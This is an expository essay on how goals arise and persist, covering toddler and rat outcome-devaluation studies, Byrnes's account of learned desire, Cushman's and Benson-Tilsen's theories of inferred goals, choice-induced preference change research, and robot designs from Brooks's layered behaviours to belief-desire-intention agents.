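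Rats show a similar effect. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats extensively on two levers that earned different foods, and the rats still pressed a lever less after its food was devalued. Rats that had only one lever, and received the second food without pressing for it, showed no such drop. Having a choice during training can apparently keep behaviour sensitive to the value of its outcome, even after enough practice to turn a single action into a habit.

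These results rule out a simple developmental stage, in which children act for outcomes once they reach a certain age, because three-year-olds can fail a test that some two-year-olds pass. Age still matters, since the youngest toddlers in the 2008 study failed even though they had trained with a choice, which should have helped them. The results fit the idea that acting for an outcome requires some minimum development and then depends on how the child learned the action. It is less clear whether the three-year-olds who failed had formed a habit. They may never have connected each butterfly with its cartoon, and the experiment didn't vary the amount of training to tell the two apart.

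Even among older children, the test works better for groups than for individuals. In *Reward devaluation in autistic children and adolescents with complex needs*, Lambrechts, Cook and colleagues (2020) showed five-year-olds the same four-second clip ten times in a row. The 18 children in the analysis then chose that clip less often, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.65), but only 12 of them showed it individually. The other six had presumably also reached the stage seen in two-year-olds. The team also tested autistic children and adolescents with severe difficulties in daily life. It expected no lasting effect, but they too lost interest in video and music rewards after repetition.

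### Why the youngest toddlers might fail

Forgetting might explain this, since a toddler who watches cartoons for several minutes could lose track of which icon plays which cartoon. Outright forgetting is unlikely, because 18-month-olds can remember how to produce an effect for about three months. But remembering what to do when they see a toy train is easier than recalling a cartoon that isn't in front of them.

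Children's memory for that sort of purpose keeps improving well after age two. Blankenship and Kibbe (2021) describe an experiment by Suddendorf and colleagues in which children saw a puzzle box that opened with a triangular key, then a new box with a square hole. In another room, they could pick from several keys. Three- and four-year-olds both picked correctly straight away, but after a delay only the four-year-olds did. A younger child may have a goal and know what would achieve it, but forget one or the other before acting.

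Another explanation is that toddlers know which action they want but can't hold back the other. Jacquey and colleagues suggest that growing self-control may contribute to the change. Kenward's results make this unlikely to be the full explanation, because the children in his test had to do more of something and had no competing action to suppress. Two-year-olds also have some control over what they have learned. After learning a sequence of six locations, 38 of them could produce more paths outside the sequence when researchers asked them to avoid it.

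Perhaps the youngest toddlers hadn't learned which icon went with which cartoon. They would have touched both icons during training even if they had learned only that touching an icon brought a cartoon. Studies show that babies can learn such connections but find it harder to use them. In one experiment that Jacquey and colleagues review, looking left produced one sound and looking right produced another. When twelve-month-olds later heard a sound, they tended to look in the direction that had produced it. Seven-month-olds did not, but their pupils widened when they looked the wrong way, as if surprised.

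The twelve-month-olds heard the sound before they had to act, which gave them help that the toddlers lacked. The cartoon test does not show the cartoon, so the child has to recall it, prompted by the icon or by wanting to see it. Children may therefore start to use an absent outcome to guide their choices at about two, even though they know what their actions do much earlier.

Older children can also learn what their actions cause and still have trouble controlling how they respond. In *Development of the acquisition and control of action-effect associations*, Eenshuistra, Weidema and Hommel (2004) had children press keys that made different sounds, then asked them to press keys in response to those sounds. The four-year-olds had learned which sounds the keys made, but they were prone to "goal neglect", or losing track of an instruction while carrying it out.

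Finally, the toddlers may still have liked the repeated cartoon. Boredom devalues an outcome less than the sickness that put rats off sugar, and it may not last. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to smokers who kept responding for tobacco after they had smoked their fill, because they knew they would want cigarettes later. Toddlers are unlikely to have been planning ahead in this way, but a weaker dislike would shift their choices less, and an experiment could easily miss the change. The youngest did choose the fresher cartoon when clips were available, so weak devaluation can explain only part of their failure.

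### From a first bite of cake to a plan

The child studies show roughly when outcomes begin to guide choice, but they don't explain how a brain gets from wanting something to planning for it. The researcher Steven Byrnes proposes an explanation in a series of posts on the brain and artificial intelligence. The overview of its latest edition, *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* (2026), traces every human desire, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to inborn drives. His example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake.

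Acting for an outcome begins with a world-model. Long before a toddler first tries cake, his brain has been learning to predict what he will see, hear and feel. This learning needs no reward, because the brain can check each prediction against what he then senses. The model comes to include grass, standing up, bakeries and cake, as well as the toddler himself eating cake.

Then he takes a bite. The taste goes to the cortex, which adds it to the world-model, and to the brainstem, where inborn circuits react to it as something very good. Another part of the brain had predicted a less enjoyable bite. He might have said beforehand that the cake would be delicious, but he didn't expect it in the way that makes a mouth water. The brainstem's reaction corrects the prediction, and from then on, thinking about eating this cake feels good. This resembles the rats' incentive learning, except that here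 a thought takes on the value of the taste.

Byrnes next tries to explain how a pleasant thought about a treat leads to a plan to get it. In his account, the brain keeps thoughts it judges good and drops those it judges bad. Over many earlier treats, it has learned that idle thoughts sometimes lead to plans, plans often lead to action, and action usually leads to the treat. Through temporal-difference learning, each stage takes on some of the value of the next.

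Suppose eating the cake is worth 1. Standing at the bakery counter leads to eating it 90% of the time, a workable plan gets him to the counter 60% of the time, and an idle thought turns into a workable plan 20% of the time. Ignoring delays, the counter is worth 0.9, the plan 0.54 and the idle thought about 0.11. Each step towards the cake feels better than the one before, so his thoughts tend to move from daydreaming to planning and then to the bakery. Because he learned these percentages from other treats, one good bite can raise the value of every step at once, and a later bite that disgusted him would lower them all.

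An earlier version of the example suggested that a thought feels more like a real plan the more strongly it activates the idea of eating cake. A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake activates that idea far more than looking up a cash machine to get money for eggs, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. The January 2026 revision therefore assumes only that some unspecified signal in the brain distinguishes workable plans from fantasies. This assumption is reasonable because people can clearly tell the two apart, but it leaves an important part of the mechanism unexplained.

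### What the cartoon tests leave out

In the cartoon test, the thought of touching an icon should bring its cartoon to mind, and the child should drop the idea if the cartoon has become boring. To pass, a child must know which icon plays which cartoon, have come to like one cartoon less, and let that change affect the action without seeing the cartoon again. The tests check whether these steps work together, so a failure doesn't show which step went wrong.

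Byrnes expects the brain to learn very early in life the general pattern in which an idle thought leads to a plan and the plan to a result. If so, the youngest toddlers probably fail because of their world-model, which may not yet bring the absent cartoon to mind. Older children don't always use such a model either, as the three-year-olds who trained with one butterfly at a time show. For them, touching a butterfly may have become good in itself, with no thought of the cartoon it would play.

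The inborn drives that begin this process are untested. The children came to the study already inclined to prefer a fresh cartoon to a stale one, and nobody traced that preference to a circuit in the brainstem. Byrnes admits that science can't yet do this for many human motives, such as his own occasional wish to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

The children also did not have to come up with a plan, because the icons were in front of them, an adult had shown them what to do, and a few touches were enough. Freier, Cooper and Mareschal (2017), in *Preschool children's control of action outcomes*, studied longer sequences of actions. Three- and five-year-olds both managed the goals of individual steps, but only the five-year-olds consistently chose steps that fitted the larger goal, an ability that takes years to develop after children first act for a simple outcome.

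Some of that development may consist of copying other people. The essay *social agency* (written in 2023, posted in 2026) argues that ordering a cake a week ahead is a socially learned habit. Its author likes cake but has never thought of doing this. The essay argues that a brain could hardly learn from reward that ordering food brings food a week later. It also claims that people mostly look at colleges because that is what one does at the end of high school.

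The point about delay is weaker than it looks, because someone with a world-model can learn the connection without reward, for example when a baker tells them the cake will be ready on Saturday. People can also learn a method from others and still use it to get something they want. The devaluation test suggests a way to distinguish planning from following a custom. If the bakery changed its recipe to one the customer hated, a planner would stop ordering, but someone following a custom might order as usual, as many people probably would with a Christmas pudding.

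The route also produces only limited commitment. Someone with a workable plan for getting cake will usually stick to it, because an idle thought about another treat is worth less to them than the next step towards the cake. But if they had equally good plans for two treats, small changes in appetite could make them switch back and forth, like the robot between its chargers.

Byrnes describes one way a plan can survive a change in appetite. A person who feels sick may find the thought of ordering next week's cake repulsive, even though they know they will enjoy it by then. They may order it anyway because they like to think of themselves as someone with foresight, and that thought makes the phone call feel worthwhile. A value about what sort of person to be sustains the goal while they feel sick.

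## People inferring goals from their own behaviour

A guest who has just eaten the last biscuit might say that he took it so nobody else would feel awkward about it. Psychologists call this **rationalization**, which means acting first and then thinking of beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable. Rationalization has a bad reputation, probably deserved in the guest's case. But people sometimes believe the reasons they invent, and those reasons can then guide their later actions.

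In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that it can be useful for people to make up reasons for what they have already done. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, and it tends to serve them well even when they have no reason in mind. By making up a reason and adopting it, they can start to think about something they previously did without thinking.

### From an instinct to a reason

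Cushman's simplest example is a baby who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back. The baby does this by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid a fall. Evolution favoured this instinct because it protects babies, so avoiding drops is an implicit goal of the baby's behaviour.

After pulling back, the baby looks for a belief or desire that would have made this sensible, such as the belief that heights are dangerous or a desire to avoid them. The baby then adopts one of these as its own. Cushman calls the new belief a "useful fiction" because it is an accurate guide to heights, even though instinct, not the belief, caused the baby to pull back.

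The benefit comes when the child has to reason about something the instinct doesn't cover. The instinct makes her pull back when she sees a drop, but it doesn't stop her from planning to climb onto the garage roof, because no drop is in view yet. A child who wants to avoid heights can reject the plan while still on the ground, so her desire now works as a simple value. Cushman offers the baby as an illustration, but gives no evidence that real babies go through the later steps.

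Cushman makes the same argument about norms. Pregnant and nursing women in Fiji avoid certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. Cushman supposes that most of these women are simply following the norm. A woman who concluded from her own behaviour that the seafood was dangerous could also decide not to feed it to a sick relative. But in a commentary published with Cushman's article, the psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that most of the mothers in the original study already believed the seafood could harm their babies. The mothers may have reached that belief in the way Cushman describes, or someone may have told them.

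Habits are harder to fit into this account, because people learn habits and beliefs from the same experiences. Someone in the habit of switching on the light presumably knows what the switch does. Cushman replies that a habit can outlast the memory behind it, as when a person avoids a restaurant without remembering what was wrong with the food. A habit can also contain a useful step that nobody has ever thought of as a goal. For example, a tennis player may rush to the net after serving because this has won her points. If she explains it as an attempt to catch her opponent off balance, she can adopt that as a goal and look for other ways to do it.

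Rationalization is one case of what Cushman calls **representational exchange**, the passing of information between instinct, habit, norms and reasoning. Information can also pass from reasoning to habit. An Olympic skier who has walked the course can rehearse it in her hotel room until her plan becomes automatic, so that she has less to work out while skiing at nearly 80 miles an hour. Habits take little computation and reasoning is flexible, so it is useful to have the same knowledge in both forms.

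### Working backwards from an action

Many beliefs could explain the same action. A woman who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite, but Cushman notes that she might also conclude that they shoot crossbows. She needs some way to rule out implausible explanations like the second.

Ordinary planning starts with beliefs and desires and arrives at an action. **Inverse planning** starts with an action and works back to the beliefs and desires that would best explain it. For each candidate, it asks how likely a person with those beliefs and desires would be to act this way, and how plausible the candidate was to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

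P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

Here a is the action, d the desires and b the beliefs. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probabilities.

Suppose the woman wants to avoid injury. She starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that snakes bite, an 80% chance that they are harmless, and a one-in-a-million chance that they shoot crossbows. She would recoil 90% of the time if she thought they bit, and 5% of the time if she thought they were harmless. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for biting and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for harmless. After recoiling, she should put the chance that snakes bite at 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%. Crossbows would explain the recoil at least as well, but they were so implausible that their probability rises only to about five in a million.

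People often make this kind of inference about each other, for instance when they see a colleague pick up an umbrella and wonder if it's going to rain. Computer scientists use a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, to work out what rewards someone is pursuing, and an artificial agent could in principle apply it to its own heuristics.

Inverse planning also suggests how the storing agent in the cheese example could derive an explicit goal from its stored number. If it also knew a lot about levers and food, it could infer that food was the most likely reason to press the lever. The idea of food would come from its world-model, and its habit of pressing would only show which part of that model mattered.

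The calculation is weak because it treats the woman's recoil as the result of her beliefs. If she knew that she recoiled by instinct from every snake, harmless or not, she could learn nothing about this one from her recoil. She could still infer that avoiding snakes probably helped her ancestors. How far she can trust her invented reason therefore depends on what shaped the instinct and whether the world has changed since. Someone who concludes from her craving for sweets that they must be good for her is using the same method. Cushman expects people to discount obvious misfires, such as leaping away from a rubber snake, rather than conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

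### Adopting the goals of an imagined agent

*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2022) suggests that people get many of their values by looking at their scattered past behaviour and asking what it would have been for if one consistent agent had been behind it all. They then adopt that agent's goals and pursue them more deliberately than before. For example, someone who has helped a neighbour with his shopping a few times may conclude that she cares about him, and start visiting even when he doesn't need anything.

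Benson-Tilsen puts more weight on repetition than Cushman does. Once a person has adopted a goal, it affects what she does, and she then interprets her new behaviour in turn. After enough rounds, her values could be much more abstract than the instincts they started from. Fear of death might arise like this. People are born with aversions to pain and other threats, and they learn to avoid illness, injury and isolation. A goal of avoiding death would account for all of these. This would also explain how evolution could produce people who want to stay alive, even though it could not encode the concept of death in their genes.

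People can interpret others in the same way. Benson-Tilsen borrows an example from the psychologist Jordan Peterson, in which a toddler reaches for a glass sculpture and her mother grabs her hand. The child can infer that the sculpture matters and begin to treat it as precious herself. Cushman also thinks that people adopt beliefs and desires they attribute to others, so this part of Benson-Tilsen's account is less distinctive. Benson-Tilsen adds that values may become tidier as they pass from parents to children. He compares this to a creole language, which is more regular than the mixture it grew out of.

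The main gap is that Benson-Tilsen has no rule for choosing between interpretations, as he acknowledges. Babies pay special attention to snakes, and a child might later conclude from this that snakes are dangerous, but she could equally conclude that they are good to eat. Babies are also fascinated by faces, and most people don't grow up thinking faces are a threat. He asks whether there is anything the hypothesis could not "explain".

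Inverse planning partly fills the gap because it favours interpretations that were plausible beforehand. But to judge which goals are plausible, a person must already have some idea of what is worth wanting. Interpreting their own behaviour can therefore add to a person's values, but it can't be the source of all of them. Rats and toddlers learn what is worth having through taste, pain and other inborn reactions, and these would still have to come first.

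Benson-Tilsen also admits that simpler explanations cover many of his examples. A man who keeps paying for repairs to an old car may have concluded from his spending that the car matters to him, or he may just have a bias towards finishing what he has started. A child who behaves like her parents may have adopted their goals or may only be copying their movements. Benson-Tilsen says it may be presumptuous to call the idea a hypothesis, because it's often unclear what it predicts that simpler explanations don't.

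### Discovering a liking or creating one

Both proposals resemble **self-perception theory**, which the psychologist Daryl Bem put forward in 1967. Bem held that people have little direct access to the causes of their behaviour, and work out their own attitudes much as they would a stranger's. A woman who notices that she always sits by the window on trains may infer that she likes the view. If she already liked it, she has discovered an existing preference. On Cushman's account, she may have had only a habit, and she starts to like the view when she accepts her own explanation.

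As Cushman describes it, Bem's theory doesn't require such explanations to be accurate, and it holds that people change only their opinion of what they want. Cushman thinks what they want changes too.

It is hard to tell which of them is right by watching the woman. If she starts booking window seats weeks ahead, she may have acquired a new desire, or she may be planning around an old one that she has finally noticed. It would help to study people whose choice had no liking behind it, because they would have no existing liking to discover. Psychologists have done this by tricking people about what they chose.

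### Choices that seem to change what people like

The research began in 1956, when Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Leon Festinger explained such results by **cognitive dissonance**, the discomfort of having acted against some of one's attitudes. In his view, people who have turned down something attractive feel better if they decide it wasn't so attractive.

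More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose someone's true liking is 7.4 out of 10 for one record and 6.6 for another. Ratings are imprecise, so she gives both a 7. When she has to choose, she will probably take the one she likes better. When she rates them again, that record is more likely to go up to 8 and the other to drop to 6. Her ratings can therefore spread apart as if choosing had changed her preferences, even though the choice only reflected a preference she already had.

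In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the free-choice experiment 10,000 times with participants whose preferences never changed. The chosen items still rose relative to the rejected ones, mainly after difficult choices, as dissonance theory predicts. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found a mathematical error in Chen and Risen's general proof. That error doesn't make the older experiments reliable, because the same false effect also appears in real people.

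Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, measured how much choosing between snacks changes people's ratings of them. They had 65 people rate pictures of sweet snacks, choose between pairs and rate them again, while another 58 gave both sets of ratings before choosing anything. In the first group, the ratings of chosen snacks rose by 5.0 points relative to those of rejected snacks. In the second group, the ratings of snacks people later chose rose by 2.6 points relative to those they later rejected, so about half of the apparent effect didn't come from choosing.

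The other half seems to be real, but it may not come from people interpreting their own behaviour. Lee and Daunizeau think that people refine their opinions while deciding, for instance by noticing that one of the biscuits has nuts in it. In support of this, ratings changed less when people were sure of them from the start. On this account, people come to like an option before they choose it, so the change can't come from interpreting the choice.

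### Tricking people about what they chose

That explanation doesn't work if people can't see the options while they are choosing. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate from 1 to 6 how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 places. The researchers then told them that two place names would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. In fact, only strings of symbols appeared, for two thousandths of a second. After each press, the screen showed two places, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one the person had supposedly chosen.

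When people rated the places again, they gave slightly higher ratings to those they thought they had chosen (p < 0.03). Ratings of the rejected places did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change for either the chosen or the rejected places. Believing that the choice was their own apparently mattered.

This experiment best fits Cushman's account because the choices reflected no hidden preference that people could discover. But the result is fragile. The rise was only about 0.07 points on the six-point scale, and the difference between chosen and rejected places fell short of the usual standard for significance (p < 0.1). The holidays were also hypothetical. Tali Sharot herself told Medical Xpress (*Current decisions shape your future preferences*, 2010) that the effect was "much smaller" than with ordinary choices.

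In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person picked for the one they turned down. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) summarizes earlier findings that people often miss the swap, give reasons for a choice they never made, and then like the substitute more. This is close to the sequence Cushman describes, although the measured increase in liking came only seconds after the choice.

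Some evidence suggests that the effects of a choice can last. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) found that people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they had chosen in difficult decisions up to three years earlier. These were ordinary choices, and only nine people in each group came back. The comparison group made its choices years after the original session, which Izuma and Murayama consider a poor control for a long-term effect.

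Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the statistical problem and found a small average effect (d = 0.26). An earlier review that included the flawed designs had found an effect of 0.61. A later meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, also concluded that the effect is real. The effect may extend beyond what people say about themselves, since *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010) reports a matching change in the striatum, a part of the brain that responds to reward.

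The evidence about what people do is worse for Cushman. He says that people choose an item more often after choosing it once, but that could be another case of a choice revealing an existing preference. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* describes an experiment in which people compared the items directly, with no sign of a change. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large, preregistered experiment in which people chose between gambles for real money. The researchers steered people's first choices by making one option plainly better, and these choices had no detectable effect on later ones. Gambles with stated odds may leave less room for a change of taste than holidays do. Still, a choice can apparently make people say they like something a little more without making them any more likely to pick it.

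### Small requests and larger ones

Research on the foot-in-the-door effect finds that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one for the same cause. In Benson-Tilsen's example, people were much more willing to put a big, ugly sign in their front garden if researchers had previously asked them to display a small one with a similar message. He suggests that people who take one step towards an aim then conclude that it is important to them.

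This would be a good example of an inferred goal, because the second sign is a new and more demanding way to support the cause. But the people may also have worried about looking inconsistent, or learned from the small sign that nothing bad happens when they agree. Past behaviour sometimes has the opposite effect. Benson-Tilsen cites Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin's review of moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. For example, someone who cycled to work all week may feel entitled to a weekend flight.

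Both results are easy to explain afterwards, because the cyclist may conclude either that she cares about the climate or that she has done her share. A theory would need a rule for choosing between interpretations to predict which conclusion she will reach, and Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't have one.

### Objections to Cushman's account

In another commentary, the philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach doubt that people rationalize their habits at all. They argue that a person whose habit works already has the belief and desire that explain it, and that people usually admit the mistake when a habit misfires. For example, a father who switches on the light in his sleeping baby's room says he forgot the baby was asleep, rather than inventing a reason for wanting light.

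Cushman replies that reward can build a habit without any belief about what the action leads to. This can happen, as it does in the storing agent with its lever. But rats usually act for an outcome before the action becomes a habit, and many human habits probably begin the same way. The objection therefore leaves Cushman with fewer good examples. The most convincing are those where someone has forgotten the original reason, or where the habit contains a useful step that they never noticed, like the tennis player's run to the net.

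Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study reasoning and communication, argue that rationalization mainly serves to protect people's reputations. They cite studies in which people rationalized less when they had acted in private. They also describe an experiment in which having to justify their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with what each society approves of. If rationalization were for learning something true about the options, there would be no reason for the results to follow local opinion.

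In his reply, Cushman accepts that there are two kinds of rationalization. People use the self-serving kind to look good and the "self-benefitting" kind to improve their reasoning, perhaps through the same mental process. This is sensible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because he can assign any harmful example to the self-serving kind. There is also some evidence that reputation can't be the full explanation. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments that found choice-induced preferences in 189 infants who couldn't yet talk and were unlikely to be concerned about their reputation.

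A different problem arises if people rationalize the same behaviour repeatedly. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, imagine a dog walker who avoids the river path for no reason she is aware of and decides that she must be afraid of it. The next day, this fear adds to her original reluctance. Suppose the reluctance has a strength of 3 and she adopts a fear of 3 to explain it. On the second day she feels an aversion of 6, so she raises her fear to 6, and on the third day the aversion is 9. Eventually she is terrified of the path, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

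She could avoid this by remembering where her fear came from and not counting the same reluctance twice. But people often forget where they got a belief, and Cushman relies on this when he explains why habits are worth interpreting. The problem is worse for Benson-Tilsen, whose hypothesis depends on many rounds of interpretation. Double counting might help explain why some people become fanatical about a cause they first took up casually.

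Dahl, Waltzer and the psychologist Tom Stafford argue that Cushman exaggerates the evidence. Cushman says the holiday experiment shows people making "gross errors", but the ratings moved by about 1% of the scale. Dahl and Waltzer note that someone who rates a holiday at 5.00 and later at 5.08 has practically the same opinion both times. Warren Tierney and Eric Luis Uhlmann add that, in studies that follow people over time, attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes.

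Cushman concedes that the effect in the holiday experiment was tiny, but he says a tiny effect is what we should expect. The choices were random, so there was nothing to learn from them, and a sensible person would conclude little from having pressed a button at a row of symbols. He expects a larger effect in someone who sits in a travel agency with the brochures, feels drawn to Greece, and tries to work out why. In reply to Tierney and Uhlmann, he compares rationalization to sleep, which takes up less of the day than being awake but makes the rest of it go better.

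The reply is reasonable, but it means the best-controlled experiments test Cushman's theory in cases where it predicts almost nothing. The person in the travel agency may already have reasons for preferring Greece, in which case she would be discovering them, as Bem's theory allows. A better test would train people to make quick, automatic choices, some of which tracked a real advantage they hadn't noticed. If Cushman is right, they should learn more from watching themselves make those choices than arbitrary ones, and should use what they learned to plan something new.

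### Whether an inferred goal takes control

A newly adopted goal still has to compete with older instincts and habits. In one of Cushman's examples, a person's habits favour cake for dessert while her reasoning favours tea. She might reason that it's Lisa's birthday and that refusing cake would disappoint Lisa, which brings her reasons into line with her habit. Or she might have the tea and gradually change the habit. Cushman suggests that whichever system she trusts more, habit or reasoning, should both choose the dessert and correct the other, but he leaves open how the brain decides which one to trust.

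Liking an option more after choosing it may help a person stick to it. Sharot and colleagues suggest that this is the purpose of the change in preferences, since it would stop people from dwelling on what they turned down or constantly changing their minds. The change could help even someone who chose by flipping a coin. But a shift of 0.07 points wouldn't hold anyone to a difficult plan.

Altay and Mercier propose a stronger source of commitment. When people give a reason for what they did, they let others know which values to expect from them, and they lose credibility if they later ignore those values. A guest who says he took the last biscuit out of consideration for others will have to be considerate next time. On this view, other people help turn his excuse into a goal by holding him to it.

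Benson-Tilsen points out that goals people have really adopted should differ from goals they only want to be seen to have. For example, a guest who has adopted the goal of being considerate should stay considerate when nobody is watching. He would have much less reason to if he cared only about his reputation.

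## Robots that commit to plans

A person can adopt a goal and still drop it at the first distraction, and engineers found that robots can too. Because engineers build every part of a robot, they can give it a goal without any means of sticking to it, or the reverse, and see what happens. The designer either writes the goal into the machine explicitly or leaves it implicit in the wiring, and these machines don't turn implicit goals into explicit ones through experience.

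### Goals in the wiring

Shakey, a robot from the early days of artificial intelligence, built a model of the room from its sensor readings, searched the model for actions that led to its goal, and carried them out. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots that worked without such a model or search. He connected sensors to motors through simple behaviours that all ran at once, and arranged the behaviours in layers so that some could override others.

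*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) describes how a robot of this kind could patrol a set of offices. One behaviour follows walls, another goes through doors and a third avoids obstacles. Going through doors overrides following walls, and avoiding obstacles overrides both. The robot gets from room to room as if it were following a planned route. Even following a wall can come from simpler parts. A robot by Maja Matarić does it without a module for following walls. One module steers towards the wall when the robot is too far away, and another steers away when it is too close.

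Maes calls the goals of such robots implicit, and says that they exist only in the designer's mind, if they exist at all. The designer gave the patrol robot behaviour that serves a goal the robot doesn't represent, as evolution did for the bacterium that swims towards oxygen. If the offices no longer needed guarding, the robot would go on patrolling until someone rewired it. Brooks left out explicit goals deliberately. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as accepting partial models of the world inside a robot but rejecting explicit representations of goals.

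Two other engineers, Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein, had the designer state the robot's goals explicitly in a formal language, which a program then turned into a circuit. The goals were only implicit in the circuit itself, so a new goal required a new circuit.

Maes's own design makes the goal explicit but stores no plan. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) gives each action a list of the conditions it needs and the effects it is expected to have, and these lists together form a small world-model. Suppose the robot's goal is a sanded board. The goal sends activation to the sanding action. Sanding can't start until the board is in the robot's hand, so the sanding action passes some activation back to the pick-up action. Seeing a board within reach also activates the pick-up action. Once the robot is holding the board, the sanding action suppresses the put-down action. At each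 moment the robot performs the most activated action that is possible, provided its activation exceeds a set threshold.

Each goal has a strength, such as 40 for sanding the board and 90 for the robot spray-painting itself, which can change over time. Setting a goal's strength to zero would cut off its activation, so this robot could pass a devaluation test. But no part of the robot stores the plan "pick up, then sand". That sequence is only the order in which activation builds up. The robot still tends to continue what it has begun because activation from earlier steps lingers, and the designer can adjust how long it lasts.

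### Dithering between food and water

A robot needs some such tendency, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot has a thirst of 10 and a hunger of 9. Water and food are ten steps apart, each mouthful of either lowers the matching need by 2, and the robot starts at the water. It always acts on whichever need is stronger.

It drinks once, lowering its thirst to 8. Hunger is now stronger, so it walks to the food and takes a bite, lowering its hunger to 7. Then thirst is stronger, so it walks back. After four drinks and four bites, it has made seven walks, or 70 steps, and has a thirst of 2 and a hunger of 1. If it had taken all four drinks before leaving the water, it would have reached the same state with one ten-step walk.

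Engineers call this rapid switching **dithering**. The robot between two chargers kept turning round because its estimates fluctuated, but this one dithers even though it measures both needs perfectly.

The problem is worse if the needs grow while the robot walks. Suppose thirst and hunger each rise by 0.1 per step. After its first drink, the robot has a thirst of 8 and a hunger of 9. The walk to the food raises them to 9 and 10, and a bite lowers its hunger to 8. The walk back raises them to 10 and 9, and a drink returns them to 8 and 9, so the robot will go back and forth for ever. If it had finished drinking first, it would have ended with a thirst of 3 and a hunger of 2.

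Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, found the same problem in simulated animals that had to eat and drink to survive and could groom each other or explore in their spare time. In one version, an animal stopped eating as soon as its energy rose back to the level at which it had started looking for food. Over 5,000 time steps, these animals ate and drank about 443 times each and never groomed or explored.

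The remedy was a latch, which keeps an animal eating until it has built up a reserve. With a large enough latch, the animals ate and drank slightly more, groomed 468 times and explored 2,037 times. A small latch didn't help, because the reserve ran out before the animals could do anything else.

A latch can also make an animal too persistent. An animal that needs only five more seconds of grooming may spend five minutes chasing another partner if its first one leaves. When Rohlfshagen and Bryson interrupted each activity five times, the animals with a strict latch groomed about once and never explored. The researchers then let an interruption release the latch, so that the animal chose again what to do. With the same number of interruptions, these animals groomed 474 times and explored 1,222 times. Of the settings the researchers tried, reconsidering at every interruption worked best.

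This kind of commitment needs only a simple mechanism. The latch only has to record that the animal began eating and hasn't finished, so it could keep a purely reactive robot at its task as easily as one that represents its goal.

### What an intention adds to a desire

A latch that keeps a robot at the water can't help it prepare for next week. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that people's intentions do help them prepare for the future, and that an intention is therefore more than the strongest desire.

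Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister on Saturday and also wants to go to a concert that afternoon. She can have both desires even though she can't do both things. Once she intends to visit her sister, she has settled which one she will do. On Saturday morning she may want to stay in bed more than she wants to catch a train. If her intention were only her strongest desire, it would have disappeared, but she can still intend to go, and get up.

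Because she intends to go, she also has to work out how to get there, which Bratman calls means-end reasoning. She looks up trains and then has to decide when to leave the house, so one intention leads to several smaller ones. Her intention also filters her options. If a friend invites her to lunch on Saturday, she can decline because it conflicts with the visit, without weighing one against the other. Finally, she keeps track of whether her plan is working and looks for a bus if the train doesn't run.

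A person doesn't intend everything she expects to happen. She may know that a trip on foot will wear down her shoes, but if it didn't, she wouldn't walk round the block to make up for it. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) describe the side effect problem, in which a badly designed program might treat every predicted consequence of a goal as a further goal. An outcome can therefore be in an agent's world-model, and follow reliably from its actions, without being an explicit goal.

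Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, turned Bratman's account into formal logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. In the basic version, the agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can, even if a rival desire becomes stronger.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Engineers could now build robots along these lines. A **belief-desire-intention agent** stores what it takes to be true, which outcomes it would like, and which of these it has committed to. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, connect the theory of such agents with working systems. Their control loop runs roughly as follows, here in a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital:

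1. The robot looks at what has just happened and lists its options. A nurse on ward 6 has asked for insulin, and the battery is at 40%, so it could fetch the insulin or recharge.
2. It deliberates, comparing the options with each other and with what it has already committed to, and chooses the insulin.
3. It adds the delivery to its intentions, together with a plan for carrying it out.
4. It takes the next step of the plan, by driving towards the pharmacy.
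5. It checks its sensors and messages, and learns that the nearest lift is out of order.
6. It drops any intention it has fulfilled or now believes to be impossible, and starts again.

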